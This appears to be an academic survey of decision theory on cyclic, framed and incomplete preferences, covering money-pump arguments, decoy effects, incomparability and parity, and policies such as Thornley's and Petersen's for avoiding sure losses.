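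Herb, as described, wants only a high return. What Fiat shares will pay does not depend on what else he could have bought, so by his own standard Fiat is the same option whether the alternative is Renault or Volkswagen. Filipović also imagines that Herb expects Italian car shares to do worse than German ones because of the countries' history in the Second World War. But if he cares only about returns, his three preferences require him to expect more from Fiat than from Renault, more from Renault than from Volkswagen, and more from Volkswagen than from Fiat. These expectations can't all be true, and even a moderate Humean can criticise preferences that rest on false beliefs.

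This answer doesn't work if Herb hates, for its own sake, owning Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. To criticise him, we have to say that some things are not worth caring about. Filipović thinks both ways of deciding what counts as a difference are bad. If it depends on the agent's own interests, almost any cycle of preferences will count as consistent, and if it depends on something else, rationality is no longer only a matter of consistency. The second view seems acceptable, though, because we can't check anyone's preferences for consistency without judging when two descriptions pick out the same option.

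Mamou would leave the judgement to a separate theory of how to represent decisions. He holds that decision theory assumes the description of each outcome already includes everything relevant to the agent. Separating the two theories is sensible, but we would still need the separate theory to deal with the second Herb.

### Preferences between options nobody could offer together

Gustafsson's limit is close to Broome's. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he proposes treating two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He uses this principle to exclude a preference not to be pumped.

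One objection is that the principle makes identity intransitive. The coffee drinker can't taste one extra lump of sugar, so rationality may seem to require her to be indifferent to it. One lump would then be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, though she can tell one from three. Gustafsson replies that she can indirectly tell one lump from two, since one lump tastes noticeably different from three and two lumps do not. We therefore need not treat one lump and two lumps as the same outcome.

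The problem is harder if Maurice prefers mountaineering to "home when the only alternative is Rome". He then has a cycle even after we divide "home" in two, because he also prefers that outcome to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But nobody could offer him a choice between mountaineering and that outcome, because mountaineering would then be the alternative to home. James Dreier called preferences of this kind non-practical. The money-pump argument seems not to apply to them, because it requires offers that someone could make.

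Gustafsson answers that Maurice can rationally care about cowardice but not about the mere fact that Rome was the alternative. Rationality therefore requires him to be indifferent between staying home when the only alternative is Rome and staying home without being a coward, so the two count as one outcome. Someone could offer him that outcome alongside mountaineering if, for instance, he had just returned from a dangerous climb, so that resting at home would not be cowardly. If he would still rather go mountaineering, he has cyclic preferences among options he could really face, and the Upfront Money Pump works on him.

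In 1996 Dreier proposed a similar check, in which Maurice imagines choosing between mountaineering and staying at home when staying would involve no cowardice. If he would stay at home, his preferences are transitive after all. Mamou objects that the check fails for Mauricette, who has the same cycle for a different reason. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because in Rome she would be homesick knowing that she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would ever choose home over mountaineering.

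This objection shows only that we must choose the right outcome to divide. For Mauricette that outcome is Rome, so we should ask whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home. Filipović's objection is more serious. Herb could sincerely report that he prefers Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen, and so pass the check. The check can therefore show that a feature explains someone's preferences, but not that the feature is worth caring about.

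### Can someone still exploit Maurice?

Redescribing the outcomes does not stop Maurice from paying an exploiter. If he holds a mountaineering trip, the exploiter can charge him to swap it for a trip to Rome, and then to swap Rome for staying at home. The exploiter can then offer the mountains again, which makes staying at home cowardly, and charge Maurice to avoid that. Broome called this unfair, comparing it to stealing someone's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the exploiter has used no knowledge that Maurice lacked. He concludes that money-pump arguments support transitivity only if we describe outcomes coarsely, as things people can trade, and that transitivity is then open to counterexamples like Maurice.

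Foresight is enough to protect Maurice from this series of offers. He can see that if he chooses to stay at home, he will be offered the mountains again, so he stops at Rome, having paid once for something he prefers. The Upfront Money Pump is a better test. Suppose he is at home, and someone offers to leave him there for $20. If he refuses, the next offer is Rome, and if he refuses that too, mountaineering. He would choose the mountains over staying at home as a coward, so refusing Rome would lead to mountaineering. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, so refusing the first offer would lead to Rome. He would rather pay $20 to stay at home than go to Rome, so he pays.

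But Maurice's $20 buys him something he couldn't have had for free. Refusing every offer would have left him at home as a coward, whereas paying lets him stay at home without ever having to turn down the mountains (assuming it isn't cowardly to buy off the offer). People often pay a little to avoid an awkward invitation, and this need not be a mistake. The candidate with the three contracts, however, pays to keep a contract she would have kept for free by refusing every offer.

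Filipović keeps the coarse descriptions and accepts that rationality doesn't always require transitivity. Maurice could then take the first acceptable option. Filipović and Broome both count Maurice as rational, but only Filipović holds that his preferences form a cycle. That difference matters less than it seems, because either way we need a reason to excuse Maurice that doesn't also excuse Herb.

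### Choosing from larger and smaller menus

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen described choices that depend on what else is on offer. A dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but would take an apple if there were two. In another of his examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea when the alternative is to go home, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

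Both people violate a standard consistency condition, which is that someone who would choose an option from a menu would still choose it if some of the other options were removed. The guest would take an apple if there were two, but not if that apple were the only one. The other person would go home if the menu included cocaine, but not if the only options were tea and going home. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) calls this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. Economists also call it Sen's Property α.

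The condition is attractive because if nothing on a large menu beats an option, nothing on a part of that menu does either. Anyone whose preferences cycle over three options will violate it once they have to choose from all three. Maurice would choose Rome from the three because staying at home would then be cowardly, but he chooses home when Rome is the only alternative.

A companion condition, expansion, requires that if someone would choose an option from each of several menus, she would also choose it from all of them combined. Gerasimou cites a result by Schwartz that, for a person who always chooses something, both conditions hold if and only if some acyclic preference relation fits her choices. A relation fits if she is always willing to choose exactly those options that nothing else on the menu beats. Choices that fit a complete and transitive ranking must satisfy a stronger condition,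 the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if she would choose X from some menu and reject Y, she must never be willing to choose Y when X is available.

Sen's guest isn't confused, because taking the last apple leaves none for anyone else. Politeness can even produce a cycle. In an example that Mamou takes from Sen, a guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but the small apple over the big one. The cycle disappears once we count what she leaves for her host as part of each option.

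In the tea example, by contrast, the person learns something about her host from the offer of cocaine. Her preferences stay the same, but she now knows what kind of tea party it is. If a friend had told her this beforehand, she would presumably have declined an invitation to tea alone as well.

### Decoys

Suppose the university offers the candidate only contract A (full professor, $5,000) and contract C (assistant professor, $6,000). It then adds an associate professorship at $4,800. The new contract is worse than A in both rank and pay, but worse than C only in pay. Psychologists call such an option a decoy. Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that adding a decoy makes people significantly more likely to choose the option that is better than it in every respect, which here is A.

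If the candidate would sign C when offered only A and C, but A when the decoy is added, she violates the same condition as Sen's guest without the guest's justification. The decoy doesn't change the pay or prestige of either job, and she was never going to accept it. It could give her a reason to switch only if she learned something from it, as the person invited to tea did from the offer of cocaine.

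Gerasimou offers a more sympathetic explanation, in which the person can't rank the two original options. She is willing to take any option that beats something on the menu and that nothing else beats, or any option if she can't rank any of them. She would sign either A or C when those are the only contracts, but when the decoy is added only A beats something, so she signs A. This satisfies the condition on smaller menus, because she was already willing to sign A without the decoy. It violates expansion, because she would sign C if the alternative were A alone or the decoy alone, but not if both were available.

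For someone who really has no ranking, this is a harmless way to choose a contract, like tossing a coin. But it gives her no reason to think that A is better. The university could have led her to sign C by instead adding a lectureship at $5,800, which is worse than C in both rank and pay.

### One option under two descriptions

José Luis Bermúdez argues that a person can rationally have conflicting preferences about the same two options, because she prefers options under a description, or frame. *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* (Dohrn, 2024) discusses Bermúdez's example of Macbeth, who can kill King Duncan or spare him. Macbeth would rather do his duty to Duncan than murder the king, but he would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution. He knows that murdering the king and bravely taking the throne are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences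 quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be an appropriate response to conflicting reasons, as long as the frames don't contradict each other or rest on false beliefs.

Bermúdez's main argument is that some reasons move us only within a frame, so stepping back to make an overall comparison weakens them. Dohrn replies that even if this is true, it doesn't follow that preferences themselves are framed, since some reasons may have no influence on a preference formed outside the frame. Francesco Guala holds that Macbeth has conflicting desires, which he must resolve before he has a preference at all.

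Dohrn adds that a preference should have some connection with action. If someone deliberately and voluntarily does one thing instead of another, he doesn't prefer the other. Since Macbeth kills Duncan, it is unclear why we should say that he preferred to spare him, rather than that he wished he could. Bermúdez points to Macbeth's remorse as evidence that he still preferred to spare Duncan. But Macbeth may have changed his mind afterwards, as Richard Pettigrew suggests, or he may have had conflicting wishes throughout. Bermúdez has also suggested that people with quasi-cyclical preferences may not be acting fully deliberately, but as Dohrn observes, that would make it harder to call them rational.

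These criticisms depend partly on how we use the word "preference". Unlike Maurice, Macbeth also can't appeal to a change in the outcome. If he kills Duncan, he gets the throne and the murder together, whichever he has in mind. Considering the act under both descriptions may help him notice reasons he would otherwise miss, but he still has to weigh them against each other.

### Naming the feature that changed

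Someone whose choices seem inconsistent can begin by naming the feature that was present in one situation and absent in the other. For Maurice it is cowardice, and for the dinner guest it is leaving nothing for the others. To judge whether the feature deserves to matter, it helps to imagine the choice without the alternative that introduced it. If Maurice wouldn't stay at home even when nobody could call it cowardly, cowardice doesn't explain his choices. If he would, he still has to decide whether cowardice is worth avoiding, which can't be settled by any condition on the form of his preferences.

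The candidate with the three university contracts has trouble naming a feature that changes with the comparison. Contract A offers the same job at the same salary whether she compares it with B or with C. She could say that signing A means passing up $500 in one case and $1,000 in the other. But she has already counted that money in favour of B and C, so she would be counting it twice unless passing it up would bother her in some further way.

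## Can it be rational to have neither a preference nor indifference?

The candidate with the three contracts ranks every pair of options, but her rankings are intransitive. Other people seem unable to rank two options at all. Joseph Raz gives the example of someone who could have a successful career as a clarinettist or as a lawyer. She has thought about both at length and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law should be enough to settle the matter, but it isn't.

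### The small-improvement argument

Let "law-plus" be the same legal career with the slightly higher salary. The argument that she has a preferential gap has three premises:

1. She does not strictly prefer music to law, or law to music.
2. She strictly prefers law-plus to law.
3. She does not strictly prefer law-plus to music.

Suppose she were indifferent between music and law, and so weakly preferred law to music. Since she strictly prefers law-plus to law, transitivity would require her to strictly prefer law-plus to music, but by the third premise she doesn't. So if her preferences are transitive, she is not indifferent between music and law, even though she strictly prefers neither.

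The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument to work on preference. In 1958, R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed the argument in 1974. Raz and others later used it to argue that two things are sometimes not equally good even though neither is better. Ruth Chang gave the argument its name.

The second premise is hard to dispute if she cares about money at all. The other two depend on how she weighs artistic fulfilment against a secure income. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) quotes a similar example from Hans Kamp, in which Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems, and we have no rule for weighing these abilities to decide who is cleverer. If she can't rank the careers because she has no rule for weighing fulfilment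 against income, a few extra dollars won't give her such a rule.

Because the proof uses transitivity, it can't show on its own that completeness is the requirement to give up. Someone could accept all three premises and still call her indifferent between music and each of the legal careers, which would make her preferences complete but intransitive, like those of the traveller with the trips to Austin and Boston. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, concludes that the argument is ineffective unless we already have a reason to favour transitivity over completeness.

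There is some reason to do so in this case, because an indifference that ignores small advantages would behave like a gap.

### Rival explanations

One can also accept that she is stuck and deny that the careers are unranked. The main explanations give different answers to the question of whether law is better than music, worse, or equally good:

| Explanation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One of these is true, but she doesn't know which |
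| Vagueness | One of these is true, but it is indeterminate which |
| Incomparability | None of these is true, and no other relation ranks the careers |
| Parity | None of these is true, but a fourth relation holds |

The least surprising explanation is that she doesn't know whether law is much better or much worse than music, and a small raise doesn't resolve that. But ignorance alone doesn't explain why she still has no preference after the raise. Suppose she thinks each career is equally likely to be the better one, and that she would lose as much by wrongly choosing one as by wrongly choosing the other. Law-plus is then a slightly better bet than music, so she should prefer it. If she doesn't, she either has no definite odds in mind or isn't treating the choice as a bet on an unknown ranking.

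Another test is whether she can rank the two careers after spending years in both. If she still can't, a hidden ranking becomes less plausible. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposed test, whether she would pay a little to postpone the decision, is less useful here because someone who expected to discover her own ranking would pay too.

### Vagueness and the collapsing argument

"Better" could have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs. It might likewise be indeterminate whether a career in law is better than one in music. A small raise would then usually leave the comparison indeterminate, just as a few extra hairs leave a borderline man borderline. On this view, we can't assert the small-improvement argument's first premise, that neither career is better, because it isn't definitely true.

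In 1997 John Broome argued that vagueness excludes incomparability. Suppose some legal careers differ only in salary. The worst paid are worse than a career in music, the best paid are better, and in a range of salaries between them, law and music are incomparable. The top of that range is presumably vague, so at some salary it is indeterminate whether law is better than music, although it is clearly false that music is better than law.

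Under Broome's collapsing principle, if it is false that Y is better than X, but not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. Consider a salary at which it is false that music is a better career than law, but indeterminate whether law is better than music. The principle implies that law is better, which contradicts the assumption that this was indeterminate. A range of incomparable careers would therefore need sharp boundaries. Since "better" is vague, Broome concludes that there is no such range and that all the cases in the middle are indeterminate.

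The collapsing principle is meant to hold for all comparatives, and Dorr and colleagues offer a counterexample with "heavier". A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue's original bronze is clearly not heavier than the statue, but it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue is heavier, so it must include some of the crown. The statue is clearly not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, but it is indeterminate whether the two together are heavier than the statue. By the principle, the two together are heavier, so the statue must lack some of the crown. Both conclusions could be true only if the statue included part of the crown and not the rest, which is certainly false.

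Several other philosophers have published counterexamples, so the collapsing argument is a weak basis for rejecting incomparability. Even without that argument, vagueness remains a good rival explanation, since nearly everyone accepts that words like "better" are vague. A defender of incomparability can answer that we may settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation and lose nothing, whereas someone who settled which career was better that way would feel she had left a real question unanswered. This is only weak evidence against the vagueness explanation, because far more depends on the choice of a career than on whether we call someone bald.

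We can explain her own attitudes in the same way. Perhaps it is determinate that she either prefers one of the careers or is indifferent, but indeterminate which of these attitudes she has. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the difference between this indeterminacy and a gap, where she has neither a preference nor indifference, is crucial for transitivity. The money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but he thinks it works if they must be complete, even if they may be indeterminate.

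### Incomparability and parity

Raz thinks some options really are incomparable, and that regarding them as incomparable can be part of valuing them properly. Suppose someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. According to Raz, they need not think companionship is worth more than any amount of money, since that would imply that anyone who took the money was acting against reason. He holds that a person can't have that kind of companionship unless she believes it is incomparable with money.

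This would explain how a gap in preferences could be more than a failure to think hard enough. But the example differs from the choice of careers, because someone who would refuse any sum seems to have a strict preference for staying, whatever she says about comparison. As Chang objects, Raz's account also appears to make incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

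Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it shows incomparability, because it rules out only "better", "worse" and "equally good". She thinks two things can be comparable in a fourth way, by being "on a par". She uses the chaining argument to show that such things are comparable. In our example, it starts with a legal career so badly paid that it is clearly worse than music, and therefore comparable with it. We then raise the salary in small steps. Chang claims that when two things are very different in kind, a small difference in a single respect can't make them incomparable if they were comparable before. So every legal career in the series is comparable with music, including the one that is neither better, worse nor equally good.

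The chaining argument has the same step-by-step form as the spectrum arguments about torture and hangnails, and it is open to the same suspicion. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that it relies on the vagueness of "comparable with", just as the argument that nobody is bald relies on the vagueness of "bald". Anyone who thinks that law and music are incomparable must also think that comparability ends somewhere in the series, so Chang's claim about small differences nearly assumes her conclusion. Boot agrees with Raz that the small-improvement argument supports incomparability rather than a fourth relation.

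It is hard to think of an observation that would distinguish parity from incomparability, because in both cases she sees neither career as better and a small raise doesn't change this. The difference matters mainly to someone who shares Chang's view that only a positive relation between two options can justify choosing one of them. If a choice is justified whenever no other option is better, she may choose either career in both cases. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013) accordingly treats parity and incomparability alike.

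Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that law is better than music if rationality requires her to prefer it, and that the two are on a par if she may rationally prefer either one. Parity would then allow her to have a definite preference for music without being mistaken, and allow someone else with the same information to prefer law. Dorr and colleagues object to his account of "at least as good", on which X is at least as good as Y if rationality requires her either to prefer X or to be indifferent. Rationality might require one or the other without requiring either in particular. X would then be at least as good as Y, and Y would not be at least as good as X, yet X would not be better than Y.

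### Ranking by unanimous agreement

A simple mathematical model can represent an agent who has neither a preference nor indifference between two options, whatever the reason for the gap. Expected utility theory represents an agent by a single utility function, but if we drop completeness, we can use a set of utility functions. The agent weakly prefers X to Y if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. Robert Aumann studied utility without completeness in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave a general account of this kind of representation in 2004. The model keeps transitivity, because if every function ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function ranks X at least as high as Z.

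Suppose the set has just two functions. The first gives more weight to artistic fulfilment and the second to a secure income.

| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 10 | 4 |
| Law | 6 | 7 |
| Law-plus | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The first function ranks music above law and the second ranks law above music, so she has a gap between the two. The raise adds half a point to law on both functions, so she strictly prefers law-plus to law. But the first function still ranks music above law-plus, by 10 to 6.5, and the second still ranks law-plus above music, by 7.5 to 4, so she also has a gap between music and law-plus.

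If she were indifferent between music and law, each function would have to score the two careers equally, and any improvement to law would make her prefer it. Here, if both of law's scores rise by the same amount, she strictly prefers law only once the increase reaches 4 points, because law then equals music on the first function and beats it on the second. If both scores fall by the same amount, she strictly prefers music only once the decrease reaches 3 points.

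We can also add weighted averages of the two functions to the set. An average ranks music above law if it gives the second function a weight of less than 4/7, and above law-plus if that weight is less than 1/2. The raise therefore changes the ranking for averages with weights between 1/2 and 4/7, but the others still disagree with one another. Adding all these averages would not change any of her preferences, because whenever the two original functions agree on a ranking, so do their averages.

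The model also gives her some guidance about risky options. An equal chance of music or law-plus has expected utilities of 8.25 and 5.75, while an equal chance of music or law has 8 and 5.5. She prefers the first gamble, although she can't rank the careers themselves. (Other gambles are harder, and philosophers disagree about whether unanimity is the right rule for them.)

The same numbers fit more than one explanation of the gap, so we can't use the model to find out which is correct. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, says incomplete preferences can be used when we have only partial information about someone's preferences, when she can't discriminate finely enough, or when several people disagree. The functions could be candidates for a ranking she has not yet discovered, or different ways of making a vague ranking precise. If her ranking is vague, it is true on every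 function that she prefers one career or is indifferent, because each function ranks every pair. If she has a real gap, disagreement among the functions means that this is false.

### Does the word "better" require a ranking?

Dorr and colleagues argue that our ordinary comparative words rule out incomparability. They defend the principle that if two things are each at least as good as themselves, then at least one of them is at least as good as the other. They extend this to "healthy", "beautiful" and every other word with a comparative form. The condition that each thing be at least as good as itself excludes things to which the word doesn't apply. For example, the square root of two isn't as tall as itself, so the principle doesn't require it to be comparable in height to the Eiffel Tower.

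Their first argument concerns an inference most people would make without thinking, that if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. This inference would fail if music and law were incomparable, because law would not be as good as music, yet music would not be better. The inference doesn't come from the word "not" alone. If a carburettor isn't part of a computer, it doesn't follow that the computer is part of the carburettor.

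A defender of incomparability could reply that when we say one paper isn't as good as another, we take for granted that they are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with the sentence "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−." If the reply were right, this sentence should seem out of place when the papers have very different strengths, but it sounds fine. But they admit that the inference to "Kyle's paper is better" is less obvious from "It is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's." They suggest that people may hear this as refusing to compare the papers, rather than as denying that Taylor's is as good.

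Their second argument uses another natural inference, that if Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, Kara is healthier than Sam. Suppose each legal career in a series pays $10 more than the last, and the first career is not good but the final one is. Then at some point a career that is not good is followed by one that is. No career in music can be incomparable with both, because if it is good, it is better than the first of the two, and if it is not good, the second is better than it. But the small-improvement argument supposed that music was incomparable with two legal careers that differ by just such a raise.

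Claiming that incomparability disappears at the boundary of "good" and resumes on either side would leave very little room for it, because we can repeat the argument with "very good" and "extremely good" and draw these boundaries almost anywhere. The claim also seems arbitrary, since careers near the boundary involve the same conflict between fulfilment and income as the others. A defender of incomparability does better to reject the inference from "healthy" to "healthier", but then has to explain why that inference seems so obvious.

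This is a serious argument, especially for anyone who accepts that "better than" is transitive because of how comparatives work, since the same kind of evidence supports comparability. Dorr and colleagues therefore think that apparent cases of incomparability are really borderline cases of vague words.

The argument has less force against preferential gaps. Dorr and colleagues allow that people can introduce technical terms that look like comparatives but don't behave like them. For example, logicians sometimes call one proposition "at least as strong as" another if it entails the other, and many pairs of propositions are unranked in this sense. "Weakly prefers" is also a technical term, and its meaning in the model with a set of utility functions allows gaps. If it is indeterminate which career is better, it is also hard to see what mistake she makes by not ranking them.

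### Is a way of reaching a ranking enough?

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends completeness as a requirement on preference itself. He takes it to require only a procedure that would yield a ranking when one compares two options. But Raz's example is someone who has compared the options and still has no ranking.

A procedure can be simple and definite without ranking every pair of options. Cailloux and Destercke describe a simplified version of a method for choosing among options using several criteria. One option counts as at least as good as another if it scores at least as well on two of three criteria and is not 2 or more points behind on any. Suppose one option scores (0, 0, 2) and another (1, 1, 0). The first does at least as well on only one criterion, and the second is 2 points behind on the third. Neither therefore counts as at least as good as the other, even though the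 method has been fully applied and no information is missing.

The woman choosing between music and law could be using a procedure of this kind. To show that she is irrational, a defender of completeness has to explain what is wrong with a procedure that sometimes returns no ranking. Gustafsson argues that she would be exploitable, and he designs a separate money pump to prove it.

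## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be led into a sure loss?

Suppose the woman who can't rank music and law already has an offer from a law firm. Someone offers to swap it for a place in an orchestra, and then to swap that place for the same law job with $20 off the salary. She doesn't prefer law to music, so she may accept the first swap. Losing $20 doesn't make her prefer music to law, so she may also accept the second. She then has a worse version of a job she could have kept by refusing the first swap.

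Ruth Chang described a money pump of this form in 1997. The woman in it can end up with a loss but doesn't have to, because she can refuse either swap without going against her preferences. If she accepts only the first, she becomes a musician, which she doesn't regard as worse than being a lawyer. The exploiter has then only traded one job for another, which he may not have wanted to do. In the Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, the candidate's preferences leave her no reasonable alternative to paying.

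### The rule of caution

To build a pump that forces the loss, Gustafsson first asks in *Money-Pump Arguments* which swap is the mistake if she accepts both. He argues that it must be the first, because when she accepts the second, the original law job is already gone and she doesn't prefer music to what she takes.

He concludes that she should follow a rule of caution. She should not give up an option to face a later choice between a soured version of it and something she doesn't prefer to it. Going on can't get her anything she prefers, and it might leave her worse off. He derives the rule from these premises:

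- Accepting both swaps is irrational.
- If a series of choices is irrational, and her beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Decision-tree separability holds, so the job she has already given up can't make the second swap irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what she will in fact choose later.

The first three premises imply that the first swap is irrational if she goes on to accept the second. The last premise then implies that the first swap is irrational even if she would keep the music job afterwards.

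The rule protects her from Chang's pump, since she simply keeps the law job. But Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump works on anyone who follows it. She again holds the law offer, and the exploiter makes her up to four offers in exchange for it. Any acceptance ends the series, and four refusals leave her with the original job. None of the deductions is large enough to give her a preference between law and music. Her reasoning again starts with the last offer:

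| The exploiter offers | If she refuses, she may end up with | She |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: music minus $20 | Law | May accept or refuse |
| Third: music | Law or music minus $20 | Must accept |
| Second: law minus $40 | Music | May accept or refuse |
| First: law minus $20 | Law minus $40 or music | Must accept |

Refusing the third offer could leave her with music minus $20 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to music, so the rule requires her to accept. Refusing the first offer could leave her with law minus $40 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to law minus $20, so she takes law minus $20 at the start. She could have kept the full salary by refusing every offer.

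The argument also assumes that if a gap survives a small loss on one side, it survives some small loss on the other. This is reasonable, since whatever makes the two careers hard to compare should affect both sides. The other premises (backward induction, unexploitability and no rational luck) are the same as in the argument against cycles. As before, she has to trust her own rationality only as long as she has made no irrational choice.

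The rule of caution itself is much harder to accept. Suppose she knows from long experience that she never settles for a worse version of a job she has refused. She can then be certain that she won't take law minus $40 after refusing law minus $20. The rule still requires her to pay $20 to avoid a choice that she knows she would make well.

Gustafsson replies that his derivation assumes nothing about what she expects to do. He suspects that people find the result puzzling because they think it would be irrational for her to depart from her usual way of breaking ties, a view that contradicts separability. The disagreement is indeed about separability. But suppose she gave up the law job with excellent evidence that she would stay in the orchestra, and then accepted law minus $20 on a whim. It seems more natural to blame the whim than the earlier choice.

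### Never taking less than one has refused

In 2023 Elliott Thornley proposed that agents with incomplete preferences follow a policy of never choosing an option that they strictly disprefer to one they have already turned down. In Chang's pump, a woman who follows this policy may give up the law job, but she will not take it back at a lower salary. In the Precaution Money Pump, she refuses law minus $20, and the policy then rules out law minus $40. She may accept music, in which case she pays nothing. If she refuses that too, the policy rules out music minus $20, so she keeps her original job and also pays nothing.

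The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes required her to choose against her own preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, provided that she knows which offers are coming, can reason by backward induction, and has transitive strict preferences. The simplest case is a choice between taking X now and going on to a later choice between Y and Z:

1. Suppose she goes on, and the policy then forces her to choose against a preference. It rules out Y because she prefers X to Y, which leaves her with Z, although she prefers Y to Z.
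2. Since she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, transitivity implies that she prefers X to Z.
3. Both possible results of going on were therefore worse than X. She could foresee this, so she would have taken X at the start, which contradicts the supposition that she went on.

The same reasoning applies to longer series. If she doesn't know what is coming or can't reason ahead, she may still lose money, but we can blame her ignorance instead of her preferences.

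The policy doesn't help the candidate with cyclic preferences. If she refuses A minus $20 and then B, the policy forbids her to take C, because she prefers B to C. She would have to keep A, although she prefers C to A. Someone whose preferences have only gaps can follow the policy without ever choosing an option when she prefers another available one.

### Is a past refusal a sunk cost?

Gustafsson discusses a similar proposal, under which a person keeps to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. Suppose she planned to keep her law job and is now offered music minus $20, the last offer in the Precaution Money Pump. She had a good reason not to plan for that result earlier, when she could have had music at full pay. But that offer is gone, and she has no preference between the two remaining jobs. Gustafsson concludes that accepting would not be irrational at that point, even though it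 would make her earlier refusal of music look like a mistake.

In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley responds to this kind of objection with a puzzle from Brian Hedden. On Monday you put $50 into one of two boxes, one holding tickets for a safari and the other tickets for a scuba-diving holiday. On Tuesday you choose a box. You can't rank the holidays, and adding $50 to either one doesn't change that. If you put the money with the safari and then go diving, you miss out on $50 you could have had with the diving. The rule of caution can't help, because the same danger arises whichever box you put the money in.

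Bradley finds a conflict between three attractive claims:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- You may choose any option if you prefer nothing else available to it.
- You may not leave the money behind on Tuesday.

Bradley gives up the second. If you rank an option at least as high as every alternative, you may choose it. But if you merely prefer no alternative to it, your preferences don't settle whether you may choose it, and you need some further way of picking. Bradley thinks some ways of picking are more rational than others. When you put the money with the safari, you commit yourself to picking consistently with that choice. The commitment requires no conscious plan or change of preference, just as someone who asserts a claim is committed to its logical consequences without having thought of them all.

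Bradley argues for honouring the commitment on Tuesday on the grounds that you have to pick somehow and that a general policy of honouring such commitments has benefits. He compares this policy to regular exercise, which is worthwhile even if you have no strong reason to exercise on a particular Tuesday.

Gustafsson could reply that this makes the policy useful but doesn't make breaking it irrational. That may be right, but someone defending gaps only needs to show that following the policy is rational, since a person who follows it never pays for what she could have kept. If she also knows that she will follow it, she doesn't need to be cautious. The money-pump argument against gaps is therefore much weaker than the one against cycles, where a person loses money just by acting on her preferences with foresight.

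### What Petersen proved

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) generalizes the idea behind Thornley's policy. Under Petersen's rule, an agent compares the results of whole plans. It discards every plan whose result is strictly worse than another available plan's, along with any plan it ranks equal to a discarded one, and repeats this until none are left to discard. It may then follow any remaining plan, unless another remaining plan beat it earlier.

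The theorems assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle of weak preferences in which at least one is strict. This condition, strong acyclicity, is weaker than transitivity. Petersen proves, among other things:

- When outcomes are certain, an agent's preferences never force it into a sure loss, even if it has no foresight at all.
- An agent that follows the rule and reconsiders its plans at every step never ends up with something strictly worse than it could have had. A similar result holds when chance affects the outcome, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
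- An agent that combines the rule with a form of backward induction avoids such losses even without that restriction.

The first result is consistent with Gustafsson's pump, which forces a loss only if the woman looks ahead and also follows the rule of caution, which Petersen doesn't impose. With no foresight, she would refuse the first offer, because she prefers her full salary to $20 less.

Comparing whole plans also prevents her from missing a gain. Suppose she holds the law job and can exchange it for music, and then music for law-plus. Thornley's policy, as stated, lets her keep the law job, since she has not yet turned down law-plus. Petersen's rule doesn't, because she could get law-plus by making both exchanges.

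### Does the policy fill in the gaps?

A critic can accept all this and still doubt that the gaps will last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences. They treat such an agent as a committee whose members each have their own utility function. The members can do better by making contracts that fill in the committee's missing preferences. Wentworth and Lorell credit the basic argument to Nate Soares.

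Thornley replies that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one rule for the committee, which is to refuse any trade for something that a member ranks below what the committee already has. A committee that follows this rule does miss gains. If one member favours income and another favours artistic fulfilment, the first will veto exchanging law for music, so they never reach law-plus, which both prefer to law. But if they looked further ahead, they could accept music as a step towards law-plus without agreeing on whether music is better than law.

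Another version of the worry concerns the policy itself. If she turns down a well-paid law job and takes up music, she must then refuse every law job worse than the one she turned down. To an observer, she seems to prefer music to all of them. In a discussion of Petersen's results, Wentworth objects that such an agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If so, it has filled the gaps in its preferences immediately instead of gradually.

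Petersen replies that picking an option does not mean preferring it. A woman who picks music when she could have had law or law-plus might pick law-plus if she faced the same choice again. Petersen also imagines a mule that can't rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it chose that direction arbitrarily and was just as willing to go the other way.

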